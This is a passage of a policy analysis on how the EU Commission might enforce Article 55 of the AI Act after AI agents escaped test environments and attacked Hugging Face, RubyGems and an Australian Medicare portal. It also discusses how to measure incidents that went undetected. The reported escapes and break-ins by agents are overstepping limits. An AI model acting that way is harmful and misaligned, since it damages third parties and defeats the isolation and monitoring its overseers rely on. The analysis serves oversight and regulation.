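The argument in the third row would let the Commission avoid most of the dispute. Even if a test is exempt, the company must have a sound risk assessment by the time it releases the model. An agent's attack on outsiders during testing is clearly relevant evidence, and a company that left it out of the assessment would have breached Article 55 on the day of release. Bloomberg's sources seem to have a bolder theory in mind, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That theory would cover models that never reach the market,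 but it is easier to challenge under Articles 2(8) and 3(63).

The dates also create a difficulty, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and RubyGems before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine model providers took effect. The duties had applied for a year by then, but the companies could argue that the EU may not punish conduct that took place before there was a fine for it. The Commission would have a stronger case against failures that continued after that date, such as not filing an incident report or not updating an assessment.

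If the companies win the argument about research, a developer will have to assess the risk that a released office agent ignores its manager's instructions, but will not breach Article 55 if a more capable unreleased model breaks into several companies. Other laws, including those on hacking and data protection, will still apply, because Article 2(8) requires research to comply with them. But those laws deal with the damage from a particular break-in and don't require the developer to assess whether it could lose control of its next model.

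### What incidents can and can't prove

A single incident can show that a failure is possible, even after a hundred clean tests. After the summer of 2026, no provider can plausibly claim that an agent would never leave its test environment and attack a third party. The consequences were also real, so the evidence doesn't depend on whether a tester built a convincing simulation.

Incidents also show things that ordinary model evaluations leave out, such as whether engineers have isolated a model's computers properly and whether anybody notices when it escapes. The RubyGems case is worrying on the second point, because the attack took place in May and the public learned about it in September from outside researchers. In Anthropic's case, no pre-release test score could have predicted that someone would connect a later test to the internet by mistake.

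Incident counts are much less reliable for comparing companies, because they depend heavily on how well each company monitors its systems and how much it discloses. Suppose company A has 20 escapes in a year and detects 18, while company B has 60 and detects only 12. If both report every escape they detect, B will report a third fewer than A despite having three times as many. A regulator that judged companies by the number of reports would punish the one with better monitoring.

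Companies also have some choice about what they disclose and when. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government didn't hear about it until September, Information Age reported in November. The Commission's requests should reduce this problem in Europe, since OpenAI and Anthropic now risk a fine for an incomplete list, though they can list only what they have detected.

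Even a complete list of incidents would not show how often they occur, because it would omit the total number of tests. Ten escapes would be alarming in a thousand tests but might reflect rare accidents in a hundred million. Anthropic stated how many test records it had searched, which makes its figures more informative than a bare count. The AI Office should ask every provider how many tests it ran, what access the agents had, and how it searched the logs. It should also ask how many of those runs were cybersecurity tests, because what a model does when told to hack a target is a poor guide to what an office agent will do.

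The Office could even estimate how many incidents everyone has missed. Biologists count fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works with two separate lists of incidents:

estimated total = (incidents on list 1 × incidents on list 2) / incidents on both

If a company lists 20 escapes, outside researchers find 10, and five appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 10 / 5 = 40. The two lists contain 25 different incidents, so about 15 remain unknown. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. But dramatic break-ins are easier for everyone to find, so the true total would probably be higher than 40.

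For manipulation, outsiders have hardly any way to compile the second list. A company that suffers a break-in can check its own logs to see which addresses the attack came from, but a voter who has been misled has no comparable record to check. An absence of reports about manipulation is therefore very weak evidence of how often it happens, and the AI Office would be wrong to shift its few experts away from the subject just because the incident reports are all about hacking.
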